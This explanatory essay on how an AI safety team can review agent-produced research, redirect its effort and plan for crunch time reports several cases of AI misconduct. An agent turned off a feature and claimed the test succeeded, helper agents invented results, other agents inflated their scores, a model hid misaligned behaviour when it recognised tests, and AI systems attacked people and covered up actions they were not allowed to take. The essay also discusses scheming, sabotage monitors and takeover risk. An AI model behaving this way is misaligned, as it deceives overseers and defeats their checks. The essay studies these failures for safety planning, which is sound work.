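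Agents have to keep records of their work before anyone can review them. In Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the research agent had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them, log every request to another model, and provide a single command that regenerated every number, table and figure in its paper. Fujimura cites Luo and colleagues, who found that logs and code reveal failures such as leaked test data far more effectively than the final paper does. The people who maintain the team's infrastructure could require all three from every agent.

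### Reviewer agents

Other agents can do some of the reading. In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), worker agents tried to improve a small language model, and reviewer agents checked the workers' conclusions against the raw records, including training data and detailed test output. A main agent used the reviews to decide what to try next. The improved models averaged 54.5 across seven tests with the reviewers and 44.7 without them. This is encouraging, but the work aimed to make a model more capable and every task had a score, so the result may not carry over to questions without scores.

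In Fujimura's experiment, a research agent built on an OpenAI model wrote five papers, each using public data to answer a question about society or the environment that the agent had chosen itself. A reviewer agent built on an Anthropic model then reran each study in 20 to 73 minutes. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five papers but still asked for major revisions to four.

All five papers would have passed a review that only reran the work, because the main faults were in interpretation. One paper treated a database as the truth and audited it with labels drawn from the same database. Another led its abstract with the largest of four estimates. In the worst case, the agent had planned a control experiment with scrambled data, which produced changes as large as the real data did. The abstract still presented the finding without the qualification that the agent's own rules required.

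The research agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms in full and the other 11 in part. That could mean the criticisms were good, or that the agents accept nearly any criticism. No human expert graded the papers, and nobody reviewed the final versions, so it is hard to know how many faults remained.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution. Two reviewers that each catch half of all errors will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same errors. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case.

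### What expert reviewers found

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a judge's job in crunch time. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and GPUs for its experiments.

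The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics and a software bug. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy."

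Each research agent also had reviewer agents, which never recommended acceptance in their own reviews. The reviewer agents raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside numerous minor complaints. The research agents treated all the objections as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

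This suggests having reviewer agents list the faults and a person pick the one or two that matter. It isn't yet clear how far to trust the lists, because both papers were bad and the experiment can't show whether the agents would have recognized a good one.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to inflate results. In five cases a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the lead agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it. The difference may come from the assignments, because Owen and Bye's agents had a score to beat and so had a reason to keep trying for a lucky result, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing papers and could report that an idea had failed. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different models.

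Two papers are limited evidence. The graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. The models are already out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

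Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because an expert on the question needed several days to grade each one properly. An hour per result is realistic for a modest experiment, but probably not for a whole research project. If a single review takes ten hours, the four judges can finish two a day instead of 20.

### Guiding agents at branch points

By the time the experts saw these papers, most of the effort had gone to waste. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then didn't change course in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. A person who checked in at hour 14 could have asked for a fairer test of the best idea.

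*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, accepts Anthropic's warning that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But it argues that people should guide agents at branch points, where the research could go in several directions, instead of reviewing the work only after it is finished. In exploratory work, one unnoticed error can invalidate everything that branches off from it, and the further the work has gone, the harder it is to trace the problem back to the decision that caused it.

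To guide a group of agents well, a person needs to know which approaches they have tried, which they have dropped and why, and which they never considered. Agents don't reliably volunteer this information. The agenda's author once asked Claude Code to test whether a feature could be defeated, and the agent reported success. Several exchanges later, the author became suspicious, searched through pages of output, and found that the agent had turned the feature off.

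People may have too many decisions to make. If all 60 groups asked for ten minutes of guidance three times a day, they would need 30 hours, and the judges have only 20. Tired people also start to approve whatever is in front of them. The agenda describes a habit of accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of thinking of a different one, and proposes putting the free-answer box above the suggestions. This might help a little, though nobody seems to have tested it. The agenda reports no experiments and lists how many agents one person can guide as an open question.

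The team of twelve could reserve guidance for the eight groups whose results are hard to check and could do serious harm. Three ten-minute conversations a day with each group would take four hours. That would leave an hour, instead of 90 minutes, for the final reading of each result, which seems worthwhile if the guidance prevents even one wasted week. To limit interruptions, agents could save their questions for fixed times and work on something else while they wait.

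The team also has to say which decisions count as branch points. Dropping the main hypothesis should be one, given what happened in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Changing the paper's central claim or starting a very expensive run could also count. Early decisions probably deserve the most attention. In *RSI-Master*, Du and colleagues identified eleven times when a review changed what the main agent did next, and seven came in the first fifth of the work.

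Besides taking time, guidance makes a judge less independent. A judge who has approved three of a group's choices has a stake in the outcome, so somebody else should do the final review. Guidance can also be too firm. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that new scientific ideas often begin as anomalies, so a system that steers agents away from everything unexpected could filter out discoveries.

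### Adding up the results

Even if every finding the judges accept is sound, somebody still has to combine the findings into a judgment about whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous mistakes at this step. Their argument assumes that none of the agents is scheming.

1. The purpose of automated alignment research is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. The estimate has to show low risk, and it also has to be accurate.

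2. Making this estimate involves hard-to-check tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous model in a position to do real harm and watch what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty on a test, and then judge how much the substitutes reveal. They also have to combine many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.

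4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to notice than people's. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people don't spot. Agents make strange mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They share training data and often the same underlying model, so their mistakes are more alike. They produce so much work that reviewers have to rush, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

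5. Other sciences correct such errors over time, as physics did when it gave up the idea that light travels through an ether. Alignment may not get the chance, because a company that trusts an overconfident assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

If all this is right, a company could check its research extensively, conclude that the next model is safe, and be catastrophically wrong.

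Some invented numbers show how shared errors produce overconfidence. Suppose a team starts with a 20% estimate that the next model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each reporting evidence that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the estimate falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The estimate becomes

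0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.02% ≈ 2%

which is about 80 times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 2%. Every paper could be well run and correctly reported, and a judge who read them one at a time would find nothing to object to.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) takes a more hopeful view and sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, people only have to check whether a number went up. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test rival interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, but a much weaker one with conceptual research.

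Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The agents also need only match the best human experts, whose work other people already know how to judge, rather than be superhuman. Since companies want to automate other sciences too, they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

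Once agents can do empirical work reliably, they could help with other tasks by running many experiments on ways for people to supervise work they can't fully check, such as breaking it into smaller pieces. They could also study how models behave in new situations and what goes on inside them, which would help people evaluate how the work was produced as well as the output. People already trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. Carlsmith acknowledges that evidence of this is harder to get for an AI.

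The two sides agree on a lot. Carlsmith accepts that building a safety case is partly conceptual work, the kind he is most worried about evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do useful experiments. One disagreement is over how much hidden judgment an experiment contains. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine adversarial testing requires somebody to choose which behaviors to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model did. Fujimura's papers support them, since all the numbers were right but the interpretations were often wrong.

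The other disagreement is about whether people can do the remaining conceptual work themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can do enough to build a first trustworthy automated researcher, which could then help with harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any current supervision method can combine findings whose errors are related, so they would expect trouble even at that first step.

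So far, the experiments mostly support Carlsmith's view that people can recognize bad research. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble rejecting the papers, and the reviewer agents found many of the same faults. But such experiments can only count errors that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about the ones nobody catches. Better agents could make those more common while making visible errors rarer.

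This can be partly tested on research that is hard for outsiders to judge but easy for specialists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having outsiders judge such work using a proposed review method, and treating the specialists' verdict as the correct answer. The team of twelve could try this on a small scale by asking the people who know the sabotage monitor to judge reports about a model's internal computations. If AI help brings their verdicts closer to the specialists', the same help might be useful for work that is too hard for even specialists to judge.

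Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its main lessons. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and its predictions would be used to score the replacement. Judges would have far less to read and fewer hidden connections to work out. However, a false theory behind all the old papers could easily carry over into the new ones.

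The most direct remedy is to record each finding's assumptions. If the person responsible for decisions can see that all ten papers rest on one theory, the team can assign its next agents to try to disprove that theory. In the example above, reducing the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the estimate from 2% to about 0.2%.

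## How a team moves its effort when conditions change

Redirection means moving people, agents and computing power from one line of work to another. Cotra expects companies' plans to fail most often at this step. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra imagined a company whose AI labor equals that of 100,000 very smart people and guessed that it might put only 100 of them on safety. That might be more than its human safety researchers had ever supplied, but it would be a thousandth of the total.

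### Why companies may not make the move

Cotra says the companies' plans don't specify what share of AI or human labor will go to safety when the time comes, so nobody could show that a company had broken its promise. Competition will also be intense, and a company that takes computing power away from its next model risks falling behind. Large organizations are also bad at sudden change. Wiblin added that if the window is short and nobody has prepared, a company could spend most of it debating whether to act.

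Cotra thinks this kind of failure is more likely than alignment being too hard. If so, much of the problem is about budgets, and a safety team can work on that part before anyone knows how hard alignment is.

Wiblin suggested that a law could require companies to use most of their computing power for something other than self-improvement, or that companies could sign a contract to use perhaps half of it for safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected the contract to raise antitrust problems. A legal quota would need a definition of safety research and auditors technically skilled enough to tell whether each team was doing it. Voluntary targets are also hard to verify, since a company can meet one by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

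Cotra proposes raising the safety share steadily as AI improves, so that the last jump doesn't have to be huge. Suppose a company gives safety 5% of the computing power it uses to run AI internally, and wants to reach 50%. If it does this in one move, the other teams lose 47% of their share. If it adds five percentage points a quarter, they lose no more than about 9% in any quarter, but the change takes more than two years. A company that waits until crunch time to start will need much bigger steps.

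Cotra would like companies to report separately how much human labor, AI labor and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use) goes to safety. The separate figures matter because a company could give its safety team thousands of agents but nobody to check their work.

Planning by shares of AI labor also makes a pause less of an all-or-nothing choice. A company can put any fraction of that labor into building stronger systems, and Cotra imagines many small pauses and redirections instead of one big stop.

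### How many people have to agree

Cotra's examples of slow and fast decisions come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A grant there usually began with a fairly junior employee, who collected the material and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior. Proposals went through two or three layers, sometimes four. If the organization needed to spend a billion dollars on research that AI had suddenly become good at, nobody would leave that to a junior employee, and Cotra didn't know what process should replace the usual one.

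Each layer of approval slows decisions and blocks some good proposals. Suppose each layer takes three working days and approves 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. With four layers, a decision takes 12 working days, or about a tenth of a six-month window, and only 41% of good proposals (0.8^4) and 3% of bad ones get through. With two layers, a decision takes six working days, and 64% of good proposals and 16% of bad ones get through. Whether the extra layers are worth having depends on how much harm a bad move does before someone reverses it.

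When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, or feared they would. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. Even working on nothing else for eight hours every working day, Cotra would have had less than five hours for each grant, and recalls being unable to look into any of them in much depth.

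Cotra later tried focusing on one area in depth. From late 2023 to mid-2024, much of Cotra's effort went into a narrow call for better tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. Cotra was fairly happy with the result but conceded that a skeptic could say that, with less effort on each grant, Cotra could have funded twice as much work across ten areas. During the same period, Cotra handled renewals of existing grants quickly, using rules of thumb such as the researcher's track record.

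Deciding routine matters quickly and a few large bets slowly probably suits an alignment team even better than a funder. A lab can move an agent back to its previous work the next morning, which is easier than taking back a grant that a foundation has already paid out.

### A procedure for the team of twelve

A procedure for moving effort among the team's four projects could have five steps. The numbers are only illustrative.

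1. Anyone on the team may propose a move. The proposal fits on half a page and states what they observed, which project gains, which project loses, and what result would show within two weeks that the move was a mistake. Agents may suggest moves too, but a judge has to adopt the suggestion, or 60 groups of agents could bury the team in proposals.

2. One named person decides by a deadline, and bigger moves need a second signature. If the deadline for a small move passes without a decision, the move goes ahead.

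3. The team approves some moves in advance and ties each to a trigger. For example, if the monitor catches one of the company's agents committing sabotage, 50 agents and two judges switch to the monitor that day. The team settles how sure it must be when it writes the trigger, using the false-alarm rule.

4. The losing project stops properly. Its agents finish any run that will end within a day and start no new ones. They save the code, the logs and a list of what they tried, so that someone can restart the project later. The judges label any results they haven't read as unchecked.

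5. Someone other than the proposer reviews the move on a fixed date. Unless the reviewer finds a reason to keep the new arrangement, the agents go back.

| Move | Who decides | Deadline | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 agents, no people | The person who sets direction | Same day | After two weeks |
| More than 30 agents, or anyone changing projects | The same person, with the agreement of the one who answers for decisions | Two working days | After two weeks |
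| Closing a project | The person who answers for decisions, after hearing objections | One week | After a month |
| A response to an agreed trigger | The whole team, in advance | None | After three days |

Step 4 is easy to skip because people like starting projects and dislike closing a colleague's. But if every proposal names only the work that should get more effort, the judges will have more to read and no extra time to read it.

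Suppose each project has 75 agents, and the monitor is improving while the project on internal computations produces only nonsense. More agents wouldn't help the second project, because it has no good way to tell a true explanation from a false one. Someone proposes moving 50 of its agents to the monitor, where a test can check their work, and lending the internal computations project a second person who defines measures. The move needs two signatures and takes at most two days. At the review, the team asks whether the internal computations project now has a test that a wrong explanation would fail. If so, the agents can return. If not, somebody should probably propose closing the project.

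Agents are much easier to move between projects than people are. An agent can start on a new project as soon as someone gives it the brief and the records, but a human judge may need weeks to learn what a suspicious result looks like in that project. The team could prepare by having each judge spend a few hours a week reading results from a second project.

### Which work to favor

A procedure determines how quickly a team can shift its effort, but the team also needs a way to choose what to work on. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* offers some rules of thumb. Magma, the plan's imaginary developer, has to decide how fast to build stronger AI, how to divide safety work between present risks and preparation for later ones, and which kinds of safety work to favor.

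Clymer gives Magma three heuristics for the period before AI speeds up AI software research more than threefold, a number he calls fairly arbitrary:

- Build stronger AI about as fast as possible, and don't let safety work slow this by more than around 5%.
- Spend most safety resources preparing for future risks, since present systems probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe.
- Within preparation, favor raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to draw safety research out of AI, and preparing very strong security.

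The first of these sounds reckless, as Clymer admits. He argues that slowing down early gains little, because the systems aren't yet very dangerous and competitors wouldn't slow down too. Moving fast brings Magma better AI labor, more convincing demonstrations of risk, more money and more influence. As systems improve, the dangers grow and these benefits shrink, so slowing down later is likely to be a good strategy.

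This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's worry. A company that has spent years protecting its speed would have to slow down sharply just when competition is fiercest, and large organizations are bad at sudden changes like that. Clymer's plan would be safer with Cotra's gradual schedule added, even if that slowed Magma by more than 5%.

The plan also gives the least guidance for the period when a team would need it most, after the threefold speed-up that Anthropic has probably already passed. Clymer finds heuristics harder to specify for this period and offers only a short list. If a coordinated pause looks achievable, Magma should always choose it. If not, and Magma is among the leaders, it should stay in the race and aim to automate its research safely. If it is likely to fall decisively behind, it should give up the race and spend much more on safety while it still has influence. Clymer holds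 the last two rules particularly weakly. One commenter expected rivals to ignore a trailing company that dropped out, and gave a leader perhaps a 15% chance of being heeded. Another replied that the company should spend everything it has left on safety rather than simply close.

The team of twelve can't act on the first heuristic, because the company's leaders decide how fast to build. The second matches how the team started, with nine people on three projects that mostly prepare for later systems. The fourth project, the monitor, deals with the company's present agents. After the speed-up, Clymer would give present risks a meaningful share of the effort but doesn't say how large. The team has 300 agents of its own to watch, which is a good reason to put more effort into the monitor.

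Clymer's most practical advice is to prepare for AI labor with complete logs of what agents do, better human oversight, better methods for evaluating safety, and ways to train agents when feedback is hard to get. The five people who maintain infrastructure and define measures already do most of this work. If the company won't yet provide 300 agents, they are the people to appoint first.

Clymer also ranks safety work by how much it improves safety for the resources it takes, how useful it is to other developers, and how much it gains from an early start. The tests for deception rank well because other companies could use them and people need time to find out how a model could cheat on them. The monitor is also useful to others, but it gains less from an early start because agents can improve it quickly once they have a good test for it. So the team should probably put people on the deception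 tests now and leave much of the monitor to agents.

### When to wait for better agents

If agents are about to improve a lot, a team may do better to postpone a project. Suppose the project would take T months with today's agents, and that agents available in w months will do the same work s times as fast. Starting now takes T months, and waiting takes w months plus T/s. Waiting finishes sooner if

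w + T/s < T, which is the same as w < T(1 − 1/s)

Suppose a team can start a ten-month project now with its current agents or wait six months for faster ones. If the later agents are five times as fast, the work takes two months, so the project ends after eight months instead of ten. If they are only twice as fast, the work takes five months and the project ends after 11, so the team should start now. The two choices finish at the same time when the later agents are 2.5 times as fast.

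But the team can also start now and let the better agents finish the job, an option the formula leaves out. After six months, four months of work remain, and agents that are five times as fast can finish that in 0.8 months.

| Choice | Later agents 5 times as fast | Later agents 2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Use today's agents throughout | Ends at 10 months, after 10 months of work | Ends at 10 months, after 10 months of work |
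| Start now and switch at 6 months | Ends at 6.8 months, after 6.8 months of work | Ends at 8 months, after 8 months of work |
| Wait 6 months, then start | Ends at 8 months, after 2 months of work | Ends at 11 months, after 5 months of work |

If the later agents can use any of the early work, a team that starts now will always finish sooner than one that waits. The advantage of waiting is that the team can do something else in the meantime. With the faster agents, waiting delays the result by 1.2 months and saves 4.8 months of work, which is worthwhile unless the result is urgent. With the slower ones, it delays the result by three months and saves three months of work. In general, each month of delay saves s − 1 months of work.

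A deadline can reverse the decision. If the company will begin training its next model in month seven, a result at 6.8 months can influence that training, but a result at eight months would come too late.

The formula also assumes that better agents speed up the whole project. If three of the ten months go to human checking that doesn't get faster, waiting six months for agents that are five times faster brings the total to 6 + 7/5 + 3 = 10.4 months, which is longer than starting now with today's agents. Some research also has to happen in order. Cotra points out that a hard theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each depending on the last, so 100 agents working in parallel would still have to wait for each step.

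Then there is the chance that the improvement doesn't come. Suppose the team puts 40% on agents that are five times as fast, 40% on twice as fast, and 20% on no improvement at all. In the last case, it waits six months for nothing and finishes after 16. The average is

0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 11 + 0.2 × 16 = 10.8 months

which is worse than using today's agents throughout. Forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by more than this, in both directions, so a team that waits should set a date on which it will start regardless.

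Some work can wait more safely than the rest. Clymer thinks defenses against extremely dangerous AI gain relatively little from preparation, since AI capable of building them could probably also work out how to use them. Work that depends on negotiation or public agreement needs an earlier start, because faster agents do little to shorten those processes. Adding security features to chips, for example, requires long negotiations with hardware companies, and government agencies have to be involved from the start. Cotra says an idea such as a treaty between the US and China also takes years to gain public agreement and become something people think of trying.

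### Two interpretability teams that changed direction

Two of the best-known teams that study models' internal computations have recently changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on practical tasks.

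Progress on the ambitious approach had disappointed the team, both in its own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques struggled with large models acting as agents and reasoning at length, which is the behavior that now matters most. Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed signs of scheming and of recognizing when they were being tested.

The team made its clearest cut to research on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the original activity. In hindsight, the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the tools would do what it wanted. It learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that detectors built from these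 features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tools were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, so the team lowered their priority without calling them useless.

The researchers still work with models' internals, investigate strange behavior in depth and test rival explanations. One of their examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, but had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team weakened that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. The best adjustment came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

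A year later, Lindsey's own team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how their training generalizes.

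The reasons were more urgent than Google DeepMind's. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone had to find out why. Problems were also becoming harder to catch by reading what models write. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking silently, people need to inspect their internal activity directly.

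Google DeepMind's team shifted its effort largely because a method had produced disappointing results, while Lindsey describes a team responding to new demands. A playbook should allow for both. Triggers based on AI progress or incidents would detect new demands, but only a regular review would reveal that a project is no longer producing useful results.

Both teams describe a shift that took about a year. That may be reasonable for people who have to learn new work, but it is longer than a short crunch time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests a faster rule for exploratory projects. Researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, then look for a practical task that would test what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on. The team of twelve could apply this rule to its own project on internal computations, and agents might finish exploring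 much sooner.

The post also advises that it is usually better to wait for more capable models when the best available tests are extremely limited. This reason to wait differs from the one in the formula because the researchers need a model that shows the behavior they want to study, and faster agents wouldn't help if no such model existed.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that choosing projects by their expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, which tend to come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. A third pointed out that curiosity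 had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

If the window is six months, the case for incremental work is stronger, because a deep theory that arrives in year three is too late. But nobody knows that the window will be six months, and exploration takes much less effort with agents than it did before. The team could protect 30 of its 300 agents from redirection and let them follow unlikely ideas. The greater demand would be on the judges' time, because such ideas are hard to check, so these agents might submit only one result a week between them.

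### Groups outside the companies

A university group or a nonprofit may decide to redirect its effort and find that it can't get the AI it needs. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and that within a few years most of it might be better spent on AI labor. Cotra advised continually testing how well AI does each grantee's work and tracking how much of the budget goes to AI, so that this share rises as AI improves. A funder could easily react too late. If AI became excellent at mathematics or technical safety research but stayed poor at evaluating grants, the funder's own staff wouldn't feel that anything had changed.

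Even a funder that reacts in time may be unable to buy access to the best AI models. A leading company could keep those models for its own use and sell only weaker versions that still beat its competitors' products. Or it could charge more for access than most outsiders can afford, because serving them would take computing power away from building its next model.

A funder can partly insure itself against a rise in the price of computing power by owning assets that rise with it, such as GPUs or shares in companies that make them. Suppose it has $100 million to spend and the price rises fivefold. If all its money is in cash, it can buy only a fifth of what it planned. If half was in assets that also rose fivefold, it has $300 million and can buy three-fifths. Shares may not follow the price that closely. GPUs are a closer match, and the funder could rent them out until it needed them, but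 it would still need permission to run the best models on them.

A team with money still can't buy access to AI if the company that makes it refuses to sell. Cotra expected the early part of crunch time to be fairly open, with the leading companies within about a month of each other and investors pressing them for revenue. Later, if AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, a small lead could grow into a large one, and the leader would need customers less.

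Some companies could end up in the same position. The options that *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists for Magma include getting access to a leading developer's internal systems and giving resources to outside safety researchers. Anyone who needs such access should negotiate it early, while developers still want their business.

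## How to write a plan for conditions that do not yet exist

A team has to write its playbook before it knows how good the agents will be, how many it will get or how long crunch time will last. People who have planned for such conditions have mostly started from today's world with one big change, from the outcome they want, or from the work they already do.

### Where to start

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, uses a method he calls nearcasting. The planner assumes that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people should do. The name comes from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if people voted today. Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast imagines a developer called Magma that is about a year away from AI that could transform science. Clymer's plan also uses Magma.

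Nearcasting prepares people for AI arriving soon, while the world still looks familiar. Thinking in advance is worth the most in that case, because people would have little warning and the least time to think. Planners can also repeat the exercise every year or so and see how their advice changes, which gives them weak feedback.

The typical mistake is to carry over some feature of the present that won't last. Four years ago, Karnofsky assumed that Magma could delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one. Cotra now expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other early in crunch time. Karnofsky also had Magma train its AI mainly on human approval, whereas developers now also train models directly on tasks that a test can score. His assumption that people would still understand little of what happens inside a model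 has held up better. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects, and compared nearcasting to predicting that the climate will warm without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. The length of a company's lead turned out to be more like the daily weather, which is hard to predict far ahead.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap works backward from handoff. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, technical safety work then has two goals: to prevent a catastrophe before handoff and to make the systems fit for people to rely on. The second goal means making them more aligned and better at safety work relative to their general abilities. Working backward helps teams find jobs that nobody is doing. A team that looked only at its current projects might never notice that it will need a way to test a model's strategic judgment.

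Planners who work backward tend to assume that everyone will take the steps the plan requires. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay that presents *AI 2040*, describes an America that "makes only good choices" while other countries behave as they naturally would. That is legitimate in a recommendation, but a safety team can't count on it. The roadmap has a smaller example, an alternative to handoff in which the leading company stops improving its models, lets rivals overtake it and passes its safety methods on to them. Greenblatt and Larsen think people may later see this as the obviously right choice, but that companies are quite unlikely to make it.

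A long scenario is also unlikely to happen exactly as written. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview about a scenario he helped write, Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working things out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to argue about, even if each one is unlikely. A detailed scenario can therefore help a team find gaps in its plan even if it is a poor guide to when events will happen.

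*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) works backward from a failure instead. This makes it harder to assume that people will make good choices, because the planner has to explain who made the bad ones. The team of twelve could try it in an afternoon. Each member would imagine that the company has released a dangerous model because of the team's own findings, then write down how it happened.

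In *Building AI Research Fleets*, Goldhaber and Hoogland (2025) describe a future of large, specialized fleets of agents, but advise teams to work forward from their existing workflows. They warn that "too much theorizing is a real risk." They recommend that researchers spend some time each week automating their own work. They also recommend that the organization keep good documentation in a few large files that agents can search, and make one person responsible for automation.

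A team that works this way finds out almost immediately whether a change helps, but it may spend months perfecting a routine that the next model makes pointless. Goldhaber and Hoogland's list of tools to try includes OpenAI's o1 pro, which is several generations old. And some jobs can't be improved this way yet because they depend on AI making a team's decisions, which no team has handed over.

The three methods suit different parts of a playbook. Working backward from success or failure can show which entries are missing. A nearcast is a good way to write the conditions that trigger each entry. The actions should mostly extend what the team already does.

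### Separate plays instead of one plan

A team also has to decide how much the parts of its plan should depend on each other. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) prefers a playbook of actions that each improve the odds to a plan whose parts depend on each other. Someone starting a company needs a plan, because doing nothing is sure to fail and several things have to go right. Karnofsky thinks AI risk is different, because the world has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of safety research stops growing and discovers nothing surprising.

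Karnofsky proposes four interventions: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Even partial success with any of them helps, more success helps more, and each is useful even if people neglect the others. For example, with imperfect security a thief might still need months to steal a model, and that delay could matter regardless of how alignment research is going.

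Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has four steps that must all succeed, and each has a 60% chance. The plan then works 13% of the time. If four separate measures instead each remove 15% of the remaining risk, a 40% risk falls to about 21%, or to 25% if one measure fails completely.

This doesn't settle the matter, because people who think disaster is nearly certain would deny that any single measure removes 15% of the risk. If several things all have to go right, that remains true when they are presented as a playbook. Karnofsky also discloses being married to Anthropic's president, which is relevant to the advice about careful AI companies. However, Karnofsky calls that option the trickiest of the four and the one with the greatest potential for harm.

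Karnofsky's playbook has no triggers. People try several things and do more of whatever works. This has probably become easier, since Karnofsky more recently told Wiblin that a large amount of concrete safety work is now ready for people to do. A team with six months also needs triggers and named owners, but it can still keep its entries independent of each other. If its response to a review backlog works only once reviewer agents are reliable, and they don't become reliable, the team can use neither the entry for the backlog nor the one for reviewer agents.

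### Assuming the worst

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, considers what a safety team should tell a company to do if the company expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Nobody makes a major breakthrough in interpretability or in supervising systems smarter than people, so the team has only somewhat better versions of current tools. Governments pass no major laws and sign no treaties. Developers build models much as they do now, but the models' written reasoning may stop being readable.

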